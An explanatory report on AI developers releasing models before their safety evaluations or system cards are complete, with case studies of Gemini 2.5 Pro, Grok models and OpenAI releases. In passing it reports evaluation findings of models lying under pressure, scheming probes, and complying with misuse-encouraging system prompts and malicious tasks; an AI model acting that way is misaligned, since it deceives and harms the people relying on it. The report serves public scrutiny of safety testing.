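# Releasing AI models before safety evaluation is complete, and what the order means for outside scrutiny

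## What does it mean to release a model before its safety evaluation is complete?

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test each new model for dangerous capabilities and unsafe behaviour, release it to people outside the company, and publish a report on the tests, but not always in that order. A developer may release a model while tests are still running, publish the report weeks after the public has the model, or publish no report. People describe all three cases as releasing a model before its safety evaluation, although they differ in what the developer knew at release and in what anyone else could find out.

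### What the tests cover

A safety evaluation covers what harm a model could do or help someone do, how it tends to behave, and how well its safeguards hold. For Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), testers asked the model multiple-choice and open-ended questions about biology, chemistry and other weapons-related fields, and experts tried to get help from it that an attacker could not get from the web alone. Google also gave the model hacking challenges. It solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Google concluded that the model had crossed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks but had not reached the level at which the company expects a heightened risk of severe harm.

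To estimate how a new model will behave in ordinary use, OpenAI replays old ChatGPT conversations and has the model write the last reply. With this method, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) estimates that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would break the company's harassment policy. Safeguard tests look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to help with something it should refuse. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for them.

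Results like these depend on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to get a model to perform as well as it can. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers failed to elicit it, or that a safeguard blocked it. Developers therefore run some tests on a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards.

The developer reports the results in a system card, which some companies call a model card. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for such reports, treats the names as interchangeable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and covers catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent with tools, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends), the model's possible welfare,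 and general capabilities. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2, which the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) went through part by part in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also has a section on how the company uses the model internally.

Developers don't use a common layout for model documentation, so someone who wants to know which version a developer tested, and when, has no standard place to look. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a public repository of models, and counted 947 different section names.

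### Who does the testing

Most of the work happens inside the developer. Anthropic states that it ran the majority of its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 evaluations in-house.

External evaluators are government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, or outside organisations, such as the nonprofit METR, that a developer has agreed to give access to. Anthropic has them test different versions of a model, with and without its training to refuse harmful requests, and considers their findings when deciding whether to launch it. What these evaluators can do depends on the terms, which *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides into access to the model, information about it, and time. With "black-box" access, the most limited kind, the evaluator can only send the model prompts and read its answers. With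 "white-box" access, the evaluator can also inspect the model's internal workings and retrain it. The time allowed ranges from none before release to more than twenty working days.

Independent researchers have no arrangement with the developer. They study the public product, or the model's weights (its trained parameters) if the developer has published them, so they can start only after release.

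*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 100,000 published test results, not only from safety tests. For 98.2% of pairings of a model with a benchmark (a standard test), only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half the cases. Some of these differences will come from how the tests were set up rather than from error, but a reader with a single score cannot tell how much another tester's would differ.

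### Why a release has no single date

A model is released when people outside the developer can use it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes release as a gradient with six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Most large developers now move a model along a similar gradient in steps.

During training, a developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and testing can start on any of them. Anthropic calls them snapshots and reports results from the final ones unless it states otherwise.

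The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer's own staff start to use the model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its public launch. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April. Definitions differ on when this stage begins. Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) counts a system as internally deployed when it is available only within the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) reserves the term for models that do privileged work, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining the company's core systems. Under this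 narrower definition, a model that staff have only tried out is "unreleased" and not yet deployed.

A developer can also require a model to pass a test before it is used internally. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. Outsiders can't easily tell how common such requirements are. Stix and colleagues' *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that the public learns about a model's capabilities at or shortly after its external launch, and that it is unclear whether companies assess internal models in the same way.

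In a limited preview, the developer gives a chosen group access to the model. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small set of trusted partners on 26 June 2026, at the US government's request, and kept testing during the preview. It published a second system card, for general availability, on 9 July. Either date could reasonably be called the release date. Some models stay in limited preview. Anthropic published a full system card for Claude Mythos Preview but restricted the model to a few partners in a cybersecurity programme. Other models are at two stages at once. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but anyone can use Fable, which has stricter safeguards, while only vetted users get direct access to Mythos.

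A public preview is open to anyone and carries a label such as "preview" or "experimental", as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did in 2025. General availability follows when the developer offers the model as a regular product.

A few developers also publish a model's weights, which makes it an open-weight model. A company that hosts a model on its own servers can cut off a user or withdraw the model, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Developers do not always control when the weights become public. Solaiman recounts that Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

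The report can also change after it is published. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated 9 July but includes test results that the company added on 3 August, and Anthropic has corrected its June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 since publishing it.

### Four situations behind one phrase

The clearest case is when a developer releases a model without running any safety tests on it. This may be deliberate. Under Google's framework, a later version of a model gets a further risk assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

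More often, the developer ran its tests on an earlier checkpoint or had not finished them. Google ran its full set of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests on what it calls "a similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro, and external testers also worked on an earlier version. Google then compared the two versions on its general capability tests, ran limited extra weapons-related tests on the final one, and judged that nothing had changed enough to require repeating the full set. That judgement may well be right, but a researcher who has only the released version cannot repeat the comparison.

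For the purposes of release, a safety evaluation is complete when the tests the developer bases its decision on have ended and someone has had time to interpret them. Testing can still continue after launch, as OpenAI says its own does in both GPT-5.6 cards, and few people would want it to stop.

A developer may also finish its tests before release but publish the report late, or not at all. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) gives a rough measure of how often results come late for social impact tests, which cover matters such as fairness and environmental impact. Of 1,493 results that developers reported on their own models, 87% appeared at release and 13% afterwards. Fairness results for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 came a year and a half late. These figures include only results that developers eventually published, so they don't measure how much testing stayed private.

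Finally, a developer may test thoroughly and publish on time without giving any outsider access before release. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces the risk of a leak and the work for the company's staff. But outsiders can then study the model only as a commercial product, whose safeguards and usage limits can hide what it is able to do.

On launch day these situations can look much the same. If a model appears without a card, the developer may have skipped the tests, may still be running them, or may simply be slow to publish. A card that arrives a month later does not settle the matter either, because the tests may date from that month. What an outsider needs is versions and dates:

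| What happened | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|
| No tests on this model | The developer's statement, or a card whose results all belong to another model |
| Tests on an earlier checkpoint, or unfinished | The exact version behind each result, and the date each test ended |
| Tests finished, report late or missing | Dated records of the tests from before release |
| No outside access before release | The evaluators' own account of whether, when and on what terms they had the model |

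In the STREAM standard, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to name the exact version they tested, list the safeguards active during the test, and state how long they allowed for interpreting results before deployment. Current reports give far less detail. Reuel and colleagues compared developers' and third parties' reports on the same tests and found that third parties had reported 16.6% of the basic settings needed to rerun a test, while developers had reported none.

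### One model, several answers

The answer depends on definitions, as an invented example shows. A company tests an early checkpoint of its model, Heron, for dangerous capabilities from 2 to 13 March, and its staff begin using the model on 9 March. More training produces the final version on 20 March. Partners get that version in a limited preview on 30 March, an external evaluator tests it from 1 to 10 April, and a public preview opens on 13 April. The company finishes its own full tests of the final version on 20 April, makes Heron generally available on 11 May, and publishes the system card on 18 May and the weights on 15 June.

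The table gives, for each stage, whether the evaluation came before or after it, depending on what counts as the evaluation.

| Stage | Company's tests of the early checkpoint (done 13 March) | External evaluator's tests (done 10 April) | Company's tests of the final version (done 20 April) | System card (18 May) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment, 9 March | after | after | after | after |
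| Limited preview, 30 March | before | after | after | after |
| Public preview, 13 April | before | before | after | after |
| General availability, 11 May | before | before | before | after |
| Publication of weights, 15 June | before | before | before | before |

The company can truthfully say that it and an outside organisation both tested Heron before the public preview, but a critic can correctly reply that the company released the preview before it had finished testing the version people were using. The reporting lag, which is the number of days between a model's first public availability and the publication of its system card, similarly depends on which release is counted. Heron's lag is 35 days, but a company that counted from general availability would report seven.

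A safety test result can delay a model's launch or change its terms only if it arrives before the launch. Developers do sometimes change their plans late. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Anthropic delayed its newest model in November 2026 to strengthen its safeguards, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might delay it again. After a launch, a developer can still restrict a model it hosts, but people will already have been using it. If the developer has published the model's weights, it can no longer restrict the model's use.

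The other is outsiders' ability to check what the developer claims. Because Heron's card was late, the public had no published claims to test the model against for five weeks. The delay didn't affect the company's decision, since the company already had the results. The unfinished tests affected that decision instead, because the company decided on the public preview without full results for the version it was about to offer. The external evaluator could have made a difference to both. It finished three days before the public preview, early enough for a serious finding to stop the launch, and if its contract let it publish, readers of the card could have compared its results with the company's.

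## Which models reached the public before their safety reports?

Between February 2025 and July 2026, at least five well-known AI systems reached the public before their developers published system cards for them. They were OpenAI's deep research, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI's Grok 4, Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5. The Gemini case is the best documented, because journalists, campaigners and British parliamentarians questioned Google about it for five months.

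### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model and said it beat rival systems on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". According to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, anyone could use the model for free from that day, and Google had published nothing about its safety tests. PauseAI, a campaign group, called a protest against Google over the case, so its commentary is partisan, but its dates agree with those in the press.

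Google gave its first explanation on 2 April. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, quote a spokesperson as saying that the company had carried out its internal evaluations before the release and that model cards were "forthcoming". A day later Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, explained the missing card to the news site TechCrunch. As TIME later recounted, Doshi said that Google had already run safety tests but regarded the release as experimental. The company would make a limited release, collect feedback, improve the model, and publish the card at the production launch. TIME also noted that, a few days before Doshi spoke, Google had opened the model to all free users of Gemini, hundreds of millions of people.

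By 9 April, Google had still not published a model card. Fortune magazine had asked whether the UK AI Security Institute or its American counterpart had tested the model, but Google had not answered. It had shared earlier generations of Gemini with the UK institute.

The card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came on 16 April, 22 days after the release, together with a "preview" version that PauseAI describes as essentially the same model. The card was only six pages long according to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, or eight according to TIME. Only a brief section dealt with safety tests, and it did not mention outside testers. Google told Fortune that a more detailed technical report would follow when the final version became fully available.

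On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google added a 17-page document with results from specific evaluations. It concluded that the model showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. Google now also said it had used "third-party external testers". A longer report followed in late June. PauseAI found that none of the reports published by then named the testers or said whether any government had taken part.

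### Unfinished tests or withheld results?

When the first card appeared, Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, suggested two explanations for why it was late and short on detail. One was that Google "hadn't finished its safety testing before releasing its most powerful model" and still had not finished in mid-April. Bankston pointed out that the card lacked key results, such as those from attempts to trick the model into giving instructions for bioweapons. The other explanation was that Google had finished the tests but had a new policy of withholding the results until it released the model to all its users.

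Google's own statements suggest that it had results and held them back. The company had said on 2 April that its tests were done, and Doshi had described almost exactly the policy that Bankston guessed at two weeks later. But Google had already given the model to all its free users, so the policy can't have depended on how many people had it. Google seems not to have considered a model card due as long as it called the model experimental.

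The card of 16 April contained few results, and the details took another twelve days, which suggests that Google had not finished testing by 25 March. But the delay could also have come from writing up results and getting them through internal review, especially if Google had planned to publish at the production launch. Dates for the individual tests would settle the question, but Google's statements to the press did not include any.

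A government safety check on Gemini 2.5 Pro had not begun when Google released the model on 25 March 2025. In August 2025 a Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company's models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. TIME then established that Google had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK institute only after the release. Google may have finished its internal tests before the release, but it would have learned of any serious problem the institute found only after the public had the model.

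### The letter from British parliamentarians

TIME got this answer while reporting on an open letter that PauseAI published on 29 August 2025 to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. Sixty members of the UK Parliament had signed it, including the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. The page for PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63. The signatories accused Google of failing to honour the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it had signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

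Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, reports that the signatories made three requests of Google. They asked it to define deployment as the point at which a model becomes publicly accessible, which would have closed the "experimental" exception. They also asked it to publish safety evaluation reports on a set timeline for every future release. Finally, they asked it to name the government agencies and other outside parties involved in testing each model and give the exact dates of that testing. Those dates would have removed the need to guess between Bankston's two explanations.

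Google replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments. It also named some of the outside testers to TIME for the first time: Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and the UK institute. TIME's report does not make clear whether the first three had the model before 25 March. The public waited 22 days for a model card, 34 days for detailed results and 157 days for the names of any outside testers.

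Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and a signatory, compared Google to a carmaker that asks the public to report back when the brakes fail. The comparison assumes that Google had not tested the model, which the evidence does not show. The letter's complaint about secrecy is much better supported, because for five months nobody outside Google and its testers could tell whether a government had examined the model, though Google could easily have disclosed this.

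### OpenAI's deep research

In February 2025, before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports on what it finds, without a system card. According to TIME, OpenAI said it had done "rigorous safety testing" but published its safety report 22 days after the release, the same lag as Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

Like Google, OpenAI said it tested first and published later. Bankston told Fortune in April that such delays were particularly disappointing because the companies had voluntarily promised these reports, first to the US government in 2023.

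### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. On 17 July Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that there was no system card and that xAI had not answered questions about whether one existed or would appear. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google had at least promised a card.

There is little evidence that xAI tested Grok 4 for safety before releasing it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, said that the company had done some safety testing, including "dangerous capability evals", but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. Both men had ties to companies with a stake in the matter, but only xAI could answer Marks's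 questions.

While Grok 4 had no system card, some users noticed that it searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on political subjects such as Israel and Palestine. xAI explained that when asked for its opinion, the model reasoned that it had none and looked up what xAI or Musk had said. When asked for its surname, the model searched the web and picked up a meme about an earlier version of Grok that had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI changed the model's instructions and published the new wording. A system card might not have covered either behaviour, but without one outsiders could not tell whether xAI had missed these problems in testing or had known about them and released the model anyway.

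xAI did eventually publish a card for Grok 4. TIME wrote on 29 August that the company had yet to release any safety report for the model, which would make the lag at least six weeks. The exact date of the first version is uncertain, but the card certainly existed by the following spring, when xAI reused one of its tests for Grok 4.20.

### Grok 4.20

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has the date 7 April 2026. By then, the company wrote, the model was already publicly available through its web and mobile apps. xAI did not say since when. If the public beta opened on 17 February, the date usually attached to it, the lag was 49 days. The card has no revision history, so an earlier version may have existed, though there is no sign of one.

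xAI described its testing in more detail than it had for Grok 4 at launch. It evaluated the model's safety throughout training. It also gave outside evaluators, whom it did not name, an "early snapshot" so that they could probe which requests the model would refuse and whether it deceived or schemed. The company's own results came from the "final deployed checkpoint" unless it stated otherwise.

xAI's model card does not show whether the company ran the reported tests before or after the beta opened in February. It gives no test dates. Developers often keep training a model during a beta, and the card does not say whether the tested checkpoint was the one people first used. If it was, xAI could have had the results before the beta opened and published them late. If the tested checkpoint came later, xAI must have run the tests after the public already had an earlier version.

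Some of the results would have been useful to people during those weeks. In a test that pressures models to lie, Grok 4.20 lied in 27% of cases, compared with 43% for Grok 4. But when a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts) encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 complied in 32% of cases, twice the rate for Grok 4. xAI attributed this increase to the model having become better at following instructions. In a separate test of openly malicious tasks, such as fraud and harassment, Grok 4.20 complied in 30% of cases.

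The company also wrote that it had added filters for restricted chemical and biological knowledge "in response to these results", which included scores at or above those of human experts on some biology tests. It did not say whether the filters were in place when the beta opened. If they were not, people were already using the model when the tests showed a need for them.

### Grok 4.5

By the summer of 2026 xAI was part of SpaceX and called itself SpaceXAI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July. *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026) dates the public launch to 9 July and says access through Cursor, a coding tool, began the day before. Since Cursor's customers are outsiders too, 8 July is the better starting point. xAI had published model cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4.1, but Grok 4.5 had none on either day, as the newsletter writer handyai also noted in *Model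 Drop*.

SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.5 is dated 14 July, six days after the launch. By then people could use the model through SpaceXAI's programming interface, its own coding tool, every Cursor plan and add-ins for Microsoft Office, but the company had not yet added it to its consumer apps or to the social network X. SpaceXAI could therefore argue that the card came before the consumer launch. That argument resembles Google's about the experimental label and has the same weakness, because people outside the company could already use the model.

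The lag was only six days, but the law had changed since 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports an argument by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that SpaceXAI may have broken a California law by launching the model without a transparency report.

The card also compares Grok 4.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol in SpaceXAI's internal test of how well models can help with AI research. Only OpenAI's chosen partners could use GPT-5.6 Sol before 9 July, so unless SpaceXAI was one of them, it ran the comparison after launching Grok 4.5. It could have tested Grok 4.5 itself weeks earlier, but the timing of the comparison suggests that the company was still assembling the card when the model went on sale.

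The safety results in the card mattered. Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, compared with 54% for Grok 4.20 and 22% for human experts. SpaceXAI called the model's knowledge in this area "sub-threshold" without saying what the threshold was. The company had given Grok 4.20 to outside evaluators for safety testing, but the Grok 4.5 card doesn't mention any outside testing. Perhaps nobody outside the company tested the model's safety before launch, or perhaps SpaceXAI just left it out of the card.

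On 20 July, SpaceXAI issued a revised card, and some of the changes affect how a reader would judge the model. One test measures how well a model can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. In the 14 July version, Grok 4.5 came first with 80.4%, while Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored zero because it refused the tasks. In the revision, SpaceXAI used the scores that other developers had reported for their own models, where possible with safeguards off. Opus 4.8 rose to 78.1%, and two other models ranked above Grok 4.5, whose score was unchanged.

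The revision also seems to have introduced a mistake. It changed Grok 4.5's score on a web research test from 85.3% to 38.4%, and Opus 4.8's from 84.8% to 40.7%. The new figures match the two models' scores on an unrelated database test a page earlier, so someone probably copied them into the wrong place. Researchers who cite the Grok 4.5 card should say which version they used.

### The lags side by side

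| System | First public availability | System card | Reporting lag | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | February 2025 | 22 days after release | 22 days | Late report; OpenAI says it had tested the tool |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, as "experimental" | 16 April 2025; detailed results on 28 April | 22 days; 34 to the detailed results | Late report; no access for the UK institute before release. Unknown: when internal tests ended, and when other outsiders had access |
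| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Published later; exact date unknown | Unknown; at least six weeks on TIME's account | Late report; an adviser to xAI says it ran tests. Unknown: which tests, and any outside access |
| Grok 4.20 | 17 February 2026, as a public beta (unconfirmed) | 7 April 2026 | 49 days if the beta date is right | Late report; outsiders tested an earlier checkpoint. Unknown: whether xAI tested the final one before the beta |
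| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026; revised on 20 July | 6 days | Late report. Unknown: when the tests ended, and any outside access |

A late report is the only one of the four situations that the evidence establishes in all five cases. There is no good evidence in any of them that the developer skipped safety testing altogether. Testing may have been unfinished when Gemini 2.5 Pro and all three Grok models were released, and outsiders can't rule this out because neither Google nor xAI has given the dates needed to do so.

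The lags are also a poor way to rank the developers. Google published a card after 22 days, but it had little in it, and actual results did not appear until day 34. SpaceXAI published its Grok 4.5 card after six days with far more in it, including results on hacking, biology and jailbreaks, although the company stated that the card's main purpose was to describe the model's capabilities.

### How common is late reporting?

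Five cases that made the news can't show how often developers publish late. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* comes closest to a broad count, though it covers social impact tests rather than tests for dangerous capabilities. Between July and October 2025, its researchers collected the reports that developers had issued with 186 model releases, along with 248 sources published after release, most of them by third parties. They scored each report in seven categories, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data. Scores ran from 0, if the developer had reported nothing, to 3, if there was enough detail to understand the test properly.

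The study's split of 87% at release and 13% afterwards comes from 1,302 and 191 instances. The larger number is 186 releases multiplied by seven categories, so it includes 873 instances in which a developer reported nothing. In the other 429, a developer disclosed something at release, though some of these disclosures were only vague mentions. If all 191 later instances contained a result, late reports made up about 31% of what developers disclosed. This figure is rough because a later report may cover a category that the developer had already reported on at release.

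Even 31% may be too low. Many of the models came out in 2025, so their developers had only a few months to publish anything late before the researchers stopped collecting data. The researchers also used the latest version of each document. If a company expanded its model card a month after launch, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the added results could count as reported at release. The method detects delays of a few weeks much less reliably than delays of half a year or more, such as those in reporting the environmental impact of Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large.

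The researchers found that late reports tended to be more comprehensive than those published at release, though they call this finding preliminary because there were so few late reports. Part of the difference probably comes from how they counted, since a developer that publishes nothing at release gets a zero, whereas a late report is in the data only because someone wrote one. Still, the Gemini 2.5 Pro case fits the pattern, as each document Google published was longer than the one before. Developers could therefore reasonably argue that a full report in April may be worth more than a thin one in March. The researchers respond that late results are less useful in practice because, by the time they appear, a model may have spread widely and people have already chosen which one to use.

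How late a developer reports is also separate from how much it reports. Google had the highest average score of the 16 developers in the study's main comparison, 1.30 out of 3, in the same year as its dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. At release, xAI had reported nothing in any of the seven categories for its three models in the full data set.

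## What reasons do developers give for releasing without a new evaluation?

Developers tend to argue that a particular release did not need its own evaluation or report, and they rarely say that they released a model untested. They may call the release a preview, say that the model is not at the frontier, cite tests of the same model running with less computing power or of a more capable related model, or argue that public use is the best way to discover risks. Each argument holds for only some releases.

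### The release is only a preview

Google's reason for Gemini 2.5 Pro was that the model was still in preview, and this has some merit. The developer is still changing the model during a preview, so a report written on the first day may soon describe a version that nobody uses. If only a few known testers have access, the developer can also watch how they use the model, ask them about problems, and withdraw it before many people depend on it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages in September 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), a limited group of organisations got it first, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days.

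Most of these benefits come from limiting who has access. Once a preview is open to everyone, the developer no longer knows who its users are, and someone planning a cyberattack can sign up as easily as a hobbyist. Calling the model a preview doesn't make it less capable. The remaining argument is that the model may change, but a developer can deal with that by naming the version in its report and publishing a revision later.

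Some previews don't carry the developer's name. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025, the model was available for two weeks under the code name Quasar on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. People outside the company used it in that time without knowing whose safety report to look for. The blogger Willison noted that an OpenAI employee let the connection slip during the launch broadcast.

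Developers can choose to evaluate previews. In January 2025 OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf, as a "research preview", and OpenAI (2025) refers to its system card for that version. Google also tested Gemini 3 Pro Preview for severe risks, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025).

### The model is not at the frontier

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model "is not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate system card.

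A dangerous-capability test is meant to show whether a model lets people do harm that they could not do before. On this reasoning, a weaker model adds little if a stronger one is already on sale and its developer has judged it acceptable. Testing also takes up scarce experts, who may be more useful elsewhere. OpenAI released two stronger models, o3 and o4-mini, in the same week as GPT-4.1, and did publish a system card for those.

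But this reasoning applies only to a model's capabilities. A model behind the frontier can still lie more often than its predecessor or be easier to trick. For many customers, the relevant comparison was between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, the older model they would be replacing. OpenAI gave them a reason to switch by reporting that human graders preferred websites built by GPT-4.1 to those built by GPT-4o 80% of the time, but it released no system card comparing the two models' safety.

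According to the encyclopedia article *GPT 4.1*, two outside teams then independently found evidence that GPT-4.1 could be more misaligned than GPT-4o. One was led by the Oxford researcher Owain Evans, and the other was at SplxAI, a startup that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. Customers would expect to find this kind of result in a system card, even though it does not mean that GPT-4.1 is dangerous.

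A model can also stay in use long after it stops being one of the most capable. OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* that it would remove GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, ten months after the model's launch, but that nothing would change for developers who used it through the API. For everyday harms such as bad medical advice, the number of people using a model matters more than whether it leads on any benchmark.

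"Frontier" has no agreed definition, so the developer decides which of its models the word covers. Mowshowitz liked the smaller GPT-4.1-mini as a practical tool but said he hated the precedent. OpenAI's argument would be easier to defend in a narrower form, where a developer could skip the costly tests for weapons-related abilities and explain why, but still report how the model behaves and how well its safeguards work.

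### It is the same model with more computing power

OpenAI launched o3-pro in June 2025 without its own system card, writing that it "uses the same underlying model as o3" and referring readers to o3's card. Johnivan (2025), in *OpenAI Releases o3-pro, an Upgrade to Its 'Most Intelligent Model'*, called o3-pro the most advanced model in its series. It is one of several "Pro" versions of OpenAI's models, which take longer to answer and cost more. They use what the company calls parallel test-time compute, in which the model works on a question several times at once and the system produces one answer from these attempts.

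A reader of the online forum LessWrong later explained the case for releasing the Pro version without a new evaluation. In this argument, a safety evaluation should establish that the underlying model is safe even if a hostile user builds software around it. Anyone with access to the ordinary version can already ask it the same question many times and have a model choose the best answer. If the ordinary version is safe under those conditions, the Pro version gives an attacker little new.

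That works only if the developer tested the ordinary version with about as much computing power as the Pro version uses, and with as good a method of choosing answers. The same reader pointed out that outsiders can't fully copy OpenAI's method, because the company hides the model's reasoning. A Pro version may therefore be better than anything an attacker could build from the ordinary one.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) calls results for the ordinary reasoning model "strong proxies" for the Pro mode, and OpenAI did not rerun most of its safety tests on that mode. It made an exception for biology, where it tested the Pro mode separately. OpenAI explained that parallel computing can raise scores and that the ordinary model was already near the "High" threshold, the level at which it requires extra safeguards. Even a small gain from extra computing could take a model over a threshold it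 is already close to.

On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro with a system card for the Thinking version. Mahajan and a co-author (2026) objected in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art) that they could find no safety results for Pro, which they considered probably the best system in the world for several kinds of risky work. They had noticed the same gap with GPT-5.2 Pro after accidentally running a biology test on it. OpenAI's December 2025 card for GPT-5.2 gives results for the Instant and Thinking versions.

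Their evidence for GPT-5.4 Pro's strength was a comparison with its two main rivals:

| Test | GPT-5.4 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 94.4% | 94.3% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 42.7% | 44.4% | 40.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 58.7% | 51.4% | 53.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 83.3% | 77.1% | 68.8% |
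| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 89.3% | 85.9% | 84.0% |

Pro scored at or near the top, although the companies used different tools in the tests that allowed them. The table shows Pro's lead over Gemini, but it has no column for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version OpenAI had tested. Whether the Thinking results were a good proxy for Pro depends on how far Pro was ahead of Thinking, which the table doesn't show.

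The post soon received a correction at the top. Readers had pointed out that Pro versions had lacked their own cards since at least o3-pro, that others had already complained about this, and that Pro was probably software built around the Thinking model. The post still maintained that the whole system should count, since OpenAI charges much more for Pro and lists it as a separate model. It also called it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI filters dangerous requests. Given the correction, the post's title is too strong, because OpenAI had evaluated the underlying model and the authors could not know whether it had also tested Pro internally.

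Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gave figures that better show how good the proxy is. OpenAI again treated most results for the ordinary model as strong proxies for Pro's, but it tested GPT-5.5 Pro separately where it thought the extra computing could change the risk. On questions about the practical know-how needed to make biological weapons, GPT-5.5 scored below the expert baseline of 80% and Pro scored just above it, at 81.67%. On a set of biochemistry tests, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32% and Pro 39.26%. The previous model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, had scored 30.97%, so the gain from GPT-5.5 to Pro was about five times the gain from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5.

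Neither result changed OpenAI's decision, because the company was already applying its High-level biological safeguards and had decided beforehand to investigate further only if there was a jump of 30 points in biochemistry. For GPT-5.5, the proxy was wrong by several points but good enough for the decision. It would not have been good enough if the ordinary model had been just below the High threshold and OpenAI had left the safeguards off.

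Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, thought testing Pro by proxy was fine in most cases. Miles Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, had complained about o3-pro mainly because the company did not explain itself. He argued that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because the results would hardly differ, it should have said so.

OpenAI has since become more open about this. For GPT-5.6, it replaced single scores with curves showing how performance changes with the amount of reasoning the model does. If a curve is still rising at the highest setting, a version with more computing power would probably score higher. The UK AI Security Institute had found such a rise with GPT-5.5, whose hacking results kept improving up to the institute's limits of 50 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt on narrow tasks and 100 million on simulated networks.

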